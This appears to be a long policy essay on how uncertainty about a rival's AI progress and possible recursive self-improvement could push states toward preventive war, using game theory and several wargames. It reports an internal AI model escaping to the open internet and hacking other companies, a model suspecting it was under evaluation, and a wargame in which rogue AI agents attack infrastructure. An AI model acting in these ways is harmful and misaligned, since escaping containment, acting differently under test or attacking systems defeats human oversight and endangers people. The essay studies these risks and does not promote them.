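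Unreleased models are even harder for a rival to detect than better algorithms, which people often publish eventually. According to IFP, American companies do not have to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. One of OpenAI's internal models recently reached the open internet and hacked into other companies, and neither California's nor New York's AI law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. If the American government depends on voluntary disclosure from its own companies, a foreign government has even less information.

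### Would anyone recognise a recursion?

If AI began to improve itself recursively, it might advance so fast that the speed-up itself would serve as a warning. Several people looked for such a speed-up in 2026 and got different answers. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests suggested its Mythos models had started a new, steeper trend, but that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up as of August.

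In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment. At the end of November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

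Both statements could be true. AI might be doing much more of the work without speeding up progress, because each advance is harder than the last. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, not that it does so without people. But a foreign analyst could cite the October statement as evidence that nothing unusual was happening and the November statement as evidence that a recursion had begun. Google DeepMind's public statements are consistent with both readings, even though the company has all the internal records.

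Independent measurements did not settle the question either. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at the old rate. The index can't show whether the extra progress came from AI researchers, more chips, better data or luck. Within about a week, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. That counts slightly against a runaway recursion at Anthropic, because one should have widened the company's lead over its competitors.

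Suppose a score above the trend appears in 80% of cases where a recursion has begun, and in 40% of cases where a company has merely spent more. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises a 2% probability of a recursion to only about 4%. A score far above the trend would be more informative, but outsiders might see it too late. If a company waits three months to release a new model during a recursion that runs at ten times today's pace, outsiders would be behind by what would take two and a half years at today's pace.

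It is also unclear when a recursion starts. A strict definition requires AI to do all of the research, but a laboratory could get there gradually, with people contributing to 88% of code changes, then 50%, then 5%. A rival might reasonably be afraid well before people stopped contributing. Even a laboratory that automated nearly everything might still be limited by its supply of chips. IFP considers it possible that full automation would only keep progress on its current trend.

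Better indicators exist inside the laboratories. IFP would like companies to publish how much of their computing goes to experiments designed by AI, how often people review the work, and how fast their internal models improve. If human involvement fell from 88% to 5% of code changes in a few months while the internal models improved much faster than before, that would be far stronger evidence than a benchmark score. FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) also calls for indicators of automated AI research and advises policymakers to ask whether the evidence is likely to arrive in time. But a rival would have to trust the company's figures or steal its records. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has criticised Mutual Assured AI Malfunction partly because it depends on observing progress that is hard to observe.

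### Testing the model itself

If a rival stole a copy of the model, or the developer offered it one for testing, the rival could skip the indirect evidence and measure directly how well the model writes code or designs experiments. The rival would have more difficulty finding out how the model would behave when nobody was testing it.

Good results on alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as intended, are weaker evidence than they look, partly because a model that suspects a test might behave better than it otherwise would. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. That doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

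A rival also can't tell from a copy how much AI contributed to the research behind it, or what the laboratory has built since. If recursive improvement were fast, the laboratory might be several generations ahead before the rival finished its tests.

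## How doubt about a rival's progress creates pressure to strike

A government that can't see what a rival's laboratories are doing has to guess, and it also has to guess what the rival suspects about it. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both want the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

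### The first-strike game

Suppose two states must each decide whether to wait or strike. The table shows the losses for one of them, and the other faces the same losses.

| This state's choice | The rival waits | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | b = 100 |
| Strike | a = 20 | c = 60 |

Neither state wants a war. A state loses 20 if it attacks a rival that was going to wait, and nothing if it leaves that rival alone. But if the rival is about to strike, striking as well reduces the state's loss from 100 to 60, because it destroys some of the weapons the rival would have used.

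Let p be the probability that the rival will strike. Waiting then has an expected cost of p × b, and striking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × a + p × c. Striking is cheaper when:

p > a / (a + b − c)

With the costs in the table, the threshold is 20/60, or one third. If a surprise attack by the rival would cost 140 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 20/100, or one fifth. A state can therefore become more ready to attack without becoming more aggressive, because it has more to lose by waiting too long.

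This is the earlier rule for acting on a doubtful warning, with c as the harm done by a justified attack. The difference is in p, because a doctor's suspicion does not affect whether an eye is diseased, but a rival may strike precisely because it thinks this government is about to.

Schelling wanted to know whether such fears could multiply through rational calculation alone. An invented example shows how they might. Suppose each government thinks of the other as drawn at random from a hundred possible governments. Ten of these would attack whatever happened. Fifteen are jumpy and would attack if they put the risk of being attacked above 5%. Another fifteen would attack if they put it above 20%, and the remaining sixty if they put it above one third. The ten aggressors alone create a risk of 10%, which is enough to make the jumpy fifteen attack. That raises the risk to 25%, so the next fifteen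 attack and raise it to 40%, at which point the remaining sixty attack too. If the jumpy fifteen had shared the sixty's threshold of one third, the risk would have stayed at 10% and only the aggressors would have attacked.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, called the threshold the "critical risk". In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he assumed that a first strike is equally bad whether or not the enemy was about to attack, so his version is a/b, or 20% with the figures in the table. He warned that if the Soviet Union's critical risk were low, even the ambiguous signs of attack that every warning system occasionally produces could make a Soviet strike look rational.

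Ellsberg's example was a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. They would add little to American retaliation, because a Soviet surprise attack could destroy them on the ground. But they would make an American first strike much more damaging, which would raise b for the Soviet Union and lower its threshold. Soviet leaders might also think an American strike more likely, since the missiles would be useful mainly for striking first. Missiles meant to deter a war could therefore make one more likely. Submarines and hardened silos carry less of this risk, because they can survive an attack and retaliate without adding much to a first strike.

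AI could have the same effect as those missiles if it helped a state find enemy submarines or disable enemy command networks, or if a rival merely believed that it might. Suppose that a rival's attack would normally do 100 units of damage to a state, but would do 300 if the rival's AI had first disabled the state's missiles. If the state sees a 20% chance that the AI can do this, the damage it expects from an attack rises to 140 if it waits. Its threshold for striking then falls from one third to one fifth, provided it can still limit the damage to 60 by striking too. Rendall and colleagues also argue that even an unjustified worry about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

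The physicist Leo Szilard observed that a state that isn't planning a surprise attack might want to give foreign spies immunity, because they may be the only people who can convince the enemy that no such attack is planned. Schelling repeats the point in a passage quoted in the forum post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated American AI laboratories as thoroughly as the Harrises believe, its officers could reassure Beijing that nothing unusual was going on, but only while that was true.

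### Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

In the first-strike game, each state fears an attack within hours or days. A government that suspects a rival of running a secret AI project has a longer-term fear. The rival may have no plan to attack anyone, but it could be too strong to resist a year from now.

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) starts from the fact that war destroys things. Two states could avoid the damage by agreeing in advance to roughly the division a war would produce. Suppose they dispute something worth 100 a year. The stronger state would win a war 70% of the time, and the war would do damage worth 10 a year to each side. The stronger state can expect 60 a year from fighting and the weaker one 20, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 65 to 35.

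Fearon gives two main reasons why they might fight anyway, and the more familiar is private information. If the weaker state has a secret advantage and believes it would win 60% of the time, it expects 50 a year from a war and will refuse an offer of 35. It can't convince its rival by explaining, because a bluffing state would say the same thing. Proving the claim might also destroy the advantage. A state whose AI has found a way into its enemy's networks can't demonstrate this without prompting the enemy to close the hole. Rendall and colleagues describe the danger that a state enters a confrontation unaware that a cyberattack has already compromised it, with both sides expecting to win.

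The other reason is that states can't guarantee they will keep their promises. Suppose the weaker state will have an AI system next year that raises its chance of winning a war from 30% to 80%. From then on, the declining state could expect only 10 a year from fighting and might have to settle for about that. Over ten years it would get 65 in the first year and a total of 90 over the next nine, 155 in all, whereas fighting now would bring an expected 600. The rising state would gladly promise to keep handing over 65 a year, since it would probably lose a war today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was strong.

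Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced breakdowns in bargaining to shifts in power that are large and rapid compared with the cost of fighting. If the same shift took decades, the rising state could compensate the declining one gradually, and each year's loss might be too small to be worth a war. An intelligence recursion that compressed a decade of AI development into one year would be close to the worst case.

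So far, we have assumed that the declining state knows the shift is coming. A government watching a rival's AI programme doesn't know that. If there is no shift, peace brings the declining state 650 over the ten years, so it should wait unless it thinks the shift is more than about 10% likely. That threshold is low only because the war does little damage. If fighting reduced the declining state's payoff by 40 a year instead of 10, it would need to think the shift about 60% likely before striking. If the reduction were 80 a year, it should wait even if it were certain of the shift, and this would probably be the case in a war between nuclear powers.

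*Peaceful Uncertainty* finds that doubt also favours peace in a fuller model, where states have to estimate future strength from past and present capabilities. War still happens, but less often than in most theories of preventive war, which assume that states foresee shifts in power.

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, because they assume that a rising state can choose whether to rise. Most large and rapid shifts in power, they argue, come from deliberate military investment. If the investment is perfectly visible, peace prevails. As Monteiro explains in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, a state that knows its build-up would provoke a preventive war decides not to build. If the state might escape detection, it may be tempted to build in secret and then present its rivals with the finished weapon. The rivals know this, so they may attack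 without conclusive evidence. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 shows how that can go wrong, since the weapons programmes the invaders cited no longer existed.

AI fits neither model neatly. A threat might help persuade a government not to start a secret superintelligence project. But companies competing to sell chatbots and coding tools could shift the balance of power without any government having chosen to. Chinese officials could track every American data centre from groundbreaking to operation, yet there might be no decision in Washington for them to deter. Even perfect visibility would not prevent such a shift unless the government was willing to stop its own companies.

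A state can also see a rival's project without knowing what it is for. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) explains how one state's attempt to protect itself can frighten another. The danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI that searches software for flaws is an example of the second condition, because defenders use it to patch the flaws and attackers use it to exploit them. States that can't tell which use a rival has planned tend to assume the worst and arm themselves, which frightens the rival in turn.

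### Whether faster progress would help

In her collection with colleagues, Sarah Kreps draws on Jervis to argue that the danger lies in the long, uncertain period before AGI, and that the world should get through it quickly. From 1945 to 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and they stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer a similar period lasts with AI, the more chances rivals have to miscalculate.

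Kreps also expects AGI to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions would look to the other side and what might follow. She imagines governments and companies running their own simulations with shared methods, rather than one system under the United Nations. Rivals who agreed on little else might then agree on which moves were likely to cause a war.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that the speed of AI progress makes a crisis likely. He expects AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. The Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build contacts between their militaries, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that saw a point of no return approaching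 might feel it had to attack on incomplete information.

Brundage also worries about a "flash war", a military version of the 2010 stock market flash crash, in which automated systems react to one another and do serious harm before people understand what is happening. Mistakes are also more likely when developers hurry. Two years ago, companies sometimes held models back for many months, but outside testers now often get days or weeks with a new model. The three leading laboratories stated in their policies that they might relax safeguards if competitors did.

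Kreps and Brundage disagree about a trade-off between how long the murky period lasts and how likely war is in each year of it. Suppose the period would last 15 years at the slow pace, with a 2% chance of war each year. The total risk would be about 26%. At the fast pace, the period would last three years, and the same yearly risk would give a total of only 6%. But if the fast pace raised the yearly risk above about 10%, it would be more dangerous than the slow pace. Powell's theory suggests that the yearly risk would rise, because the same shift in power would arrive in larger steps.

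The calculation also assumes that the period of confusion will end. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from an American think tank, warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither a distinct nor an observable event. If so, governments could pass through the years in which Kreps expects the most confusion without noticing, and would then still be guessing, but about much more powerful systems.

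Kreps wants both speed and openness, and she assumes that governments and companies can see benchmark results, the scale of training and other signs of capability. She admits that a state that opens up may lose ground to one that doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. But she argues that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, so they could open up in small, verifiable steps. For now, Brundage has the stronger case, because AI companies have become more secretive as progress has sped up.

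### What leaders believe about AI

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, thinks the pace of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. A leader would start a war over AI only if he or she saw a reason to attack and decided that the attack was worth its likely consequences. Deterrence has usually held, even between states that hate each other. It can fail when leaders think peace would be worse than a dangerous war, as Japan's leaders did in 1941. Mueller can imagine China's leaders feeling similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the AI race.

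Chinese leaders might also feel no pressure to strike. Mueller points out that China could let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it needed, and count on putting the technology to better use. Its leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company. Sabotage would make little sense in either case, because it would damage research that China hoped to copy or did not fear.

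The threat of retaliation in kind may not restrain a state that feels desperate. If China were behind, it might accept losing its own data centres in order to destroy American ones, a trade Mueller compares to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen. Small or secret attacks are even harder to deter, since the attacker may hope to avoid being identified.

Mueller advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. This is hard because AI companies attract investors by promising enormous change, and foreign governments hear the same promises. Reporting can also make a proposal sound more threatening than it was. A CNAS report recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, has an automated incident monitor that then listed the report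 under the title *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026) and described the idea as widely criticised. An official in Beijing who read only that entry would have some reason to think an American attack more likely.

Fearon, whose 1995 paper explained why a fast-rising rival is dangerous, doubts that AGI would cause such a rapid shift in power between nuclear states. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it far too dangerous. Fearon compares great-power conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict since then to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Even a country with a huge lead in AI would have to accept more of that risk than an opponent that might care more about the outcome.

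To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of an opponent's nuclear weapons at once or block nearly every one in flight. Fearon expects both to remain infeasible, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse in full. If a strike had 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, the whole strike would work only about 37% of the time. The defender could also add decoys, move launchers at random, disconnect command systems from outside networks, or hide weapons inside the attacker's country in advance.

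Someone can always reply that a superintelligence would find a way around each of these. Fearon calls this style of argument "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Rendall and colleagues are less willing to set limits on what a superintelligence could do. They compare people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon is right that a policy can't rest on assuming unlimited powers, but the gorilla comparison is a fair reason not to be certain about the limits.

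In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) reaches a conclusion like Fearon's by looking at ordinary warfare. Good commanders avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would often lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was brilliant, but the attacking army could have been cut off if the French and British had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but that gamble could still have failed. Weisiger concludes that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders believe claims about its immediate effects that a sober assessment wouldn't support.

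A leader who wrongly believes that a rival is about to become unbeatable has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely but takes more seriously each side's fear that the other will attack, because in a crisis or the first days of a war, even a small supposed advantage could become a reason to strike.

### The RAND study of preventive attack

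The most direct study of whether leaders would attack comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, built a framework and applied it to three scenarios. The framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version:

- the character of the expected shift in power
- how well different kinds of preventive attack would work
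- what they would cost
- whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable anyway.

The last variable covers more than war. A leader might expect the rival to make extreme demands once it became stronger, and see little difference between giving in to them and losing a war.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. The risk is highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these gains to come quickly and the first country to keep its lead. Slow adoption reduces the risk, because a state that is behind can still hope to catch up.

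They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, keeps this finding. It is surprising because the state that is behind seems to have more to fear. One likely explanation is that a state with AGI has seen the technology work in its own laboratory, so it knows what it would lose if a rival caught up. It may also have new weapons that make an attack cheaper and more likely to succeed.

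If that explanation is right, the government with the best evidence about AGI is also the most tempted to attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a related dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make leaders more willing to use force, but saying nothing would leave them unprepared.

The study's main remedy is to make attacks less useful by spreading AI development over many protected data centres, so that no single site is essential. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. But scattered and hardened sites are harder for a rival to watch. Mueller accepts that no government can get the full benefit of both protecting its sites and leaving them vulnerable enough to reassure rivals.

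*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more pessimistic because it starts from a different game, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding superweapons and the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse. The conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of AI.

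In Schelling's game, a state waits if it is sure its rival will wait, so good information can keep the peace. In Root's basic game, the state would attack even then. The first-strike table would match Root's game if a were negative, meaning that attacking a peaceful rival brought a gain. The four RAND variables are partly a way to judge whether leaders see such a gain. If they do, showing them that the rival has no plans to attack won't help keep the peace.

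### When clear evidence brings war closer

Kreps hopes that clearer evidence would calm governments, but Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, suspect that governments are calm partly because they lack evidence. Leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. This complacency is dangerous because they will underestimate the risk of losing control of AI, but it also makes them less likely to start a war to stop a rival's programme.

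Uncertainty might push a leader who does take AGI seriously either toward a strike or away from one. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a repost of a RAND summary, says that it could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger of unknown size. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify a war. If that unreliability holds leaders back, better intelligence would remove an obstacle to war.

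These views are compatible if governments differ in how much evidence they require before attacking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is about to start a recursion. A frightened cabinet would attack at any probability above 5%, and a cautious one only above 60%. With no further evidence, the frightened cabinet attacks and the cautious one waits. If both had a perfect signal, which appears whenever the danger is real and never otherwise, each would attack in exactly 10% of cases. The signal would therefore lower the frightened cabinet's chance of attacking from 100% to 10%, but raise the cautious cabinet's from zero to 10%.

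Rival nuclear powers probably resemble the cautious cabinet, because a war would do them so much damage. A perfect signal could therefore well make an attack between the United States and China more likely, so removing the ambiguity in today's evidence would not necessarily reduce the danger.

The example leaves out what the rival would do if it knew that the signal existed. According to Debs and Monteiro, it might never start the project, because it would expect to be caught and attacked. The 10% would then shrink, and a clear signal would prevent wars. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on the same deterrent effect. For this to work, the signal has to come while the rival can still stop without losing too much, and the rival has to believe that the threatened attack would happen and succeed. A satellite picture of a building site might come early enough, but it wouldn't show a recursion.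 Proof that a recursion will start next month would be specific enough, but the rival would already have spent its money and be very close to its goal.

Such late proof is more dangerous when it is common knowledge, because the rival then has to expect an attack on its data centres and may prepare its forces. The other state will notice the preparations and raise its own estimate of p. Within days, two states that began by disagreeing about computing could be in the first-strike game, each with good reason to think the other is above its threshold. If the proof had arrived in a secret report, the cabinet could have considered it without alarming the rival.

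The Cuban Missile Crisis began with an unusually clear warning of this kind. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy saw photographs of Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The missiles would soon be ready to fire, so he had little time to act, and his military chiefs recommended air strikes. Rendall and colleagues cite the episode as evidence that a nuclear power may risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and they consider this especially likely during an evident recursion.

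But clear evidence doesn't have to lead to an attack. In 1964 American officials knew that China would soon test its first atomic bomb, and they had studied ways of destroying the programme. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk publicly announced the coming test more than two weeks before it happened. State Department planners had concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power much. American leaders are unlikely to conclude the same about a Chinese superintelligence if they even partly believe what AI companies say about the technology.

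Clear evidence also helped Kennedy. He had about a week to decide before the Soviet Union learned that he knew about the missiles, and after he chose a blockade instead of air strikes, he could show the photographs to allies and to the United Nations. When the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave way, ships took the missiles home, and American aircraft photographed them on the decks. A state that agreed to halt recursive AI self-improvement could promise to delete its models but keep a copy on a few hard drives, which aerial photography could not detect.

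## What officials did in simulated AI crises

Theorists disagree about whether doubt over a rival's AI makes a government more or less likely to attack, and no government is known to have decided whether to attack a rival over AGI. The closest evidence so far comes from games in which officials and other specialists play the leaders.

### A rival whose AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes an experiment that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They played the leaders of Green State, which has a treaty with Orange State, a small country that has a dispute at sea with Purple State. Green and Purple both have nuclear weapons that would survive a first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that players would be less likely to act on their opinions of China or Russia.

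CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups and put them in separate rooms. The groups had the same forces, goals and news, and differed only in their intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its armed forces, intelligence services and foreign policy, and that the two sides were about equal. The other group knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. Neither group knew that CSIS had scripted Purple to escalate in every round, whatever the players did.

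In the first round, which simulated a crisis short of war, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu covered diplomacy, information, military moves and economic pressure, with six levels of severity for each. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in the average severity of those responses. Players in both groups combined several kinds of pressure and looked for a way out of the crisis.

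The groups' discussions differed more than their choices. The group that didn't know about Purple's AI wanted more diplomacy, both direct and through third parties, and suggested moving ships and aircraft away from Purple. It also wanted more surveillance to find out whether Purple was using AI that might misread Green's intentions. Some players worried that Purple would notice the surveillance and feel pressure to send forces of its own, but they decided that the information was worth the risk. The surveillance would therefore have given Purple more ambiguous evidence about Green.

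The better-informed group also wanted more surveillance and had a similar worry about how Purple's automated warning systems would classify it, but expected them to treat it as routine because extra surveillance is common and wars are rare. This base-rate argument is sound, but it depends on Purple's engineers not having set the alarm to go off at a very low probability of attack for fear of missing one.

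There was also slight evidence that the groups differed in how hard they pushed. The informed group chose the mildest level of response ten times, and the uninformed group chose it four times. The third level made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices and 36% of the informed group's. CSIS interprets this as an attempt by the uninformed players to test Purple's capabilities, which they couldn't look up.

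In the second round, Purple fired about 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, killing four of Green's military advisers and as many as 20 of Orange's personnel. Players then chose a military response and said which part of Purple's network of sensors, computers, commanders and weapons they wanted to hit. The informed group leaned towards the systems that process information and support decisions, hoping to slow the crisis, though its players worried that striking data centres could also hit power supplies and kill civilians. The uninformed group leaned towards the weapons themselves, since it didn't know how Purple made decisions. Again the difference was not statistically significant, and the groups also didn't differ significantly in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

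The informed and uninformed groups differed significantly only in the third round, after Purple had attacked Green's early-warning radars, satellites, airfields and ports with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Everyone agreed that the two countries were at war. The informed group chose limited strikes and tried to leave Purple a way to back down. The uninformed group chose a harder conventional response, and its players argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate".

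### How much 29 players can show

With 14 or 15 players in each group, CSIS could reliably detect only very large effects. If not knowing about a rival's AI doubled the share of officials who choose a forceful response, from 30% to 60%, CSIS would find a significant difference with a standard test only about one time in three. To find it four times out of five, CSIS would have needed about 42 players in each group.

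So a null result was likely whether or not there was an effect. It would have occurred about 64% of the time with an effect and 95% of the time without one, a likelihood ratio of about two thirds. Someone who thought beforehand that an effect was 50% likely should still think it 40% likely. The early rounds are therefore only slight evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, which CSIS writes that they run contrary to.

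Even these figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because they are calculated as if the 29 players chose independently. The players talked to one another before choosing, and one persuasive person could have influenced everyone in the room.

The significant result in the third round also deserves some caution. CSIS reports six comparisons between the groups. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant about 26% of the time. The uninformed group had also put more effort into diplomacy, and the script had Purple attack anyway. Its players may have responded more forcefully because diplomacy had failed, not because they still lacked information about Purple's AI.

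The experiment also can't separate the effect of knowing how good Purple's AI was from the effect of getting good news. The informed group learned that it was about as good as Green's, which is fairly reassuring. Nobody learned that Purple was far ahead, so we can't tell from the result how officials would react to clear evidence of the danger they fear most. CSIS suggests adding groups that face weaker or stronger rivals and recruiting more players from outside the United States.

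I would still take the pattern seriously as a hypothesis.

Doubt about the rival made officials more eager to talk while talks seemed possible, but more violent once talks no longer did. If larger experiments found the same thing, it would be best to clear up doubt about AI before fighting starts.

### When an AI weapon misfires

The Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University, runs a larger game about the United States and China. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a stand-off near Taiwan between an aircraft carrier group and a crowd of small Chinese militia boats. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis.

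The teams first had to set rules for a new AI weapon. Some learned that it was very accurate and others that it wasn't, and some had a well-trained crew and others a poorly trained one. The president then used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militia members. In the second move, teams had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo.

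China's posture had a detectable effect on what the teams recommended, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training did not. This suggests that the experts cared more about what the rival wanted than about how well the weapon worked. But the weapon's accuracy may still matter somewhat, because each side of each comparison would have had only about 24 teams. With so few, a doubling from 30% to 60% in the share of teams making a given recommendation would have been detected only slightly more than half the time.

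The teams also had information that a real government might lack. They knew that the weapon had malfunctioned and which kind of China they faced. Chinese leaders in the same crisis would have seen only that an American weapon had killed their people.

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist describes playing a version of the game from the Chinese side in autumn 2025. The players were congressional staff and China specialists acting as senior Chinese military leaders. A naval commander wanted to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the area. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests. At that accuracy, a system would have a 64% chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent judgements.

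The journalist's group allowed the system only if people gave the final order to fire. Every other group set the same condition and kept it however dangerous the crisis became. The system malfunctioned anyway and killed American troops. American politicians called for retaliation, and Chinese intelligence reported that the United States was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. The players had no obvious way to prove to Washington that they had been cautious, because a deliberate attack followed by a false apology would have looked much the same.

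### Two Moonshots

RAND's exercises are less like experiments, but they are closer to the problem facing a cabinet that suspects a rival of an intelligence recursion. Each lasts two hours and has 10 to 16 players, who act as the president's most senior security advisers. In Two Moonshots, the players first heard about a Chinese crash programme to reach AGI, and then heard from an American company that said it had already succeeded.

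According to Predd and colleagues, the players' advice depended largely on how far they believed these claims, which they could not test, and on two other judgements. One was whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who thought it would wanted a more aggressive response, and more seriously considered measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China less stable. The other was how dangerous AI itself was. Players who worried more about this were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

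The other judgement was how much time was left, which depended on what each player meant by AGI. A player who took it to mean a system that can improve itself might think the government had weeks, while a player who took it to mean a system that does office work very well might think it had years. The two could give the president opposite advice even if both fully believed the company's announcement.

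The aggressive options would also have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. That is risky when the claim is in doubt, because those procedures give other departments a chance to object or ask for proof. If officials bypass them because they believe time is short, that belief may be less likely to be checked.

To speed up American AI development, players often called for more investment and looser energy rules. They also saw opportunities to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data.

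All of these would help the United States if the Chinese programme were real. But Chinese officials would see much of this activity and could reasonably take it as a sign that the American company's claim was true.

Rich Girven, who wrote about the exercises for RAND, lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. The American company's claim would be the easier of the two to verify, because the government could send people to test the system, but the players still wanted the government to build the capacity to do so.

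### An attack with no known author

The Robot Insurgency exercise began with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. Somebody had attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and the computers that control water and power, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. The players had to advise the president before anyone knew who was responsible. Smith and colleagues describe which response players favoured for each suspect.

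| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Chinese engineers to help shut down infected networks. The players could not commit to either the military response or close cooperation until they knew who was responsible.

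The officials looked for "no-regret" options, meaning steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Such steps would buy time, but some would not look harmless to Chinese officials. A country that suddenly protects its military command systems may be recovering from an attack or preparing to launch one. The Soviet Union's precautions during Able Archer were ambiguous in the same way.

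Waiting was uncomfortable too, because the players didn't know whether more attacks were coming. This uncertainty pushed them towards more aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. Some wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but they didn't know which ones were most at risk or whether the government could switch them off.

The news that AI agents were responsible, and were now taking over factories, ruled out some of the worst mistakes, but much remained unclear. The agents didn't communicate, so players had to guess what they wanted. Players also asked for ways to find out where such agents came from, who owned them, and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. A state might have built the agents and lost control of them, or released them on purpose, so knowing that AI agents were responsible was not enough to establish whether another government was to blame.

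By the time the players had a clear answer, the agents had spread so far that many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

Players had a similar problem in the Societal Warfare games, which RAND researchers ran seven times between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs a campaign that exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs and escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and to decide who was responsible while the answer was still useful.

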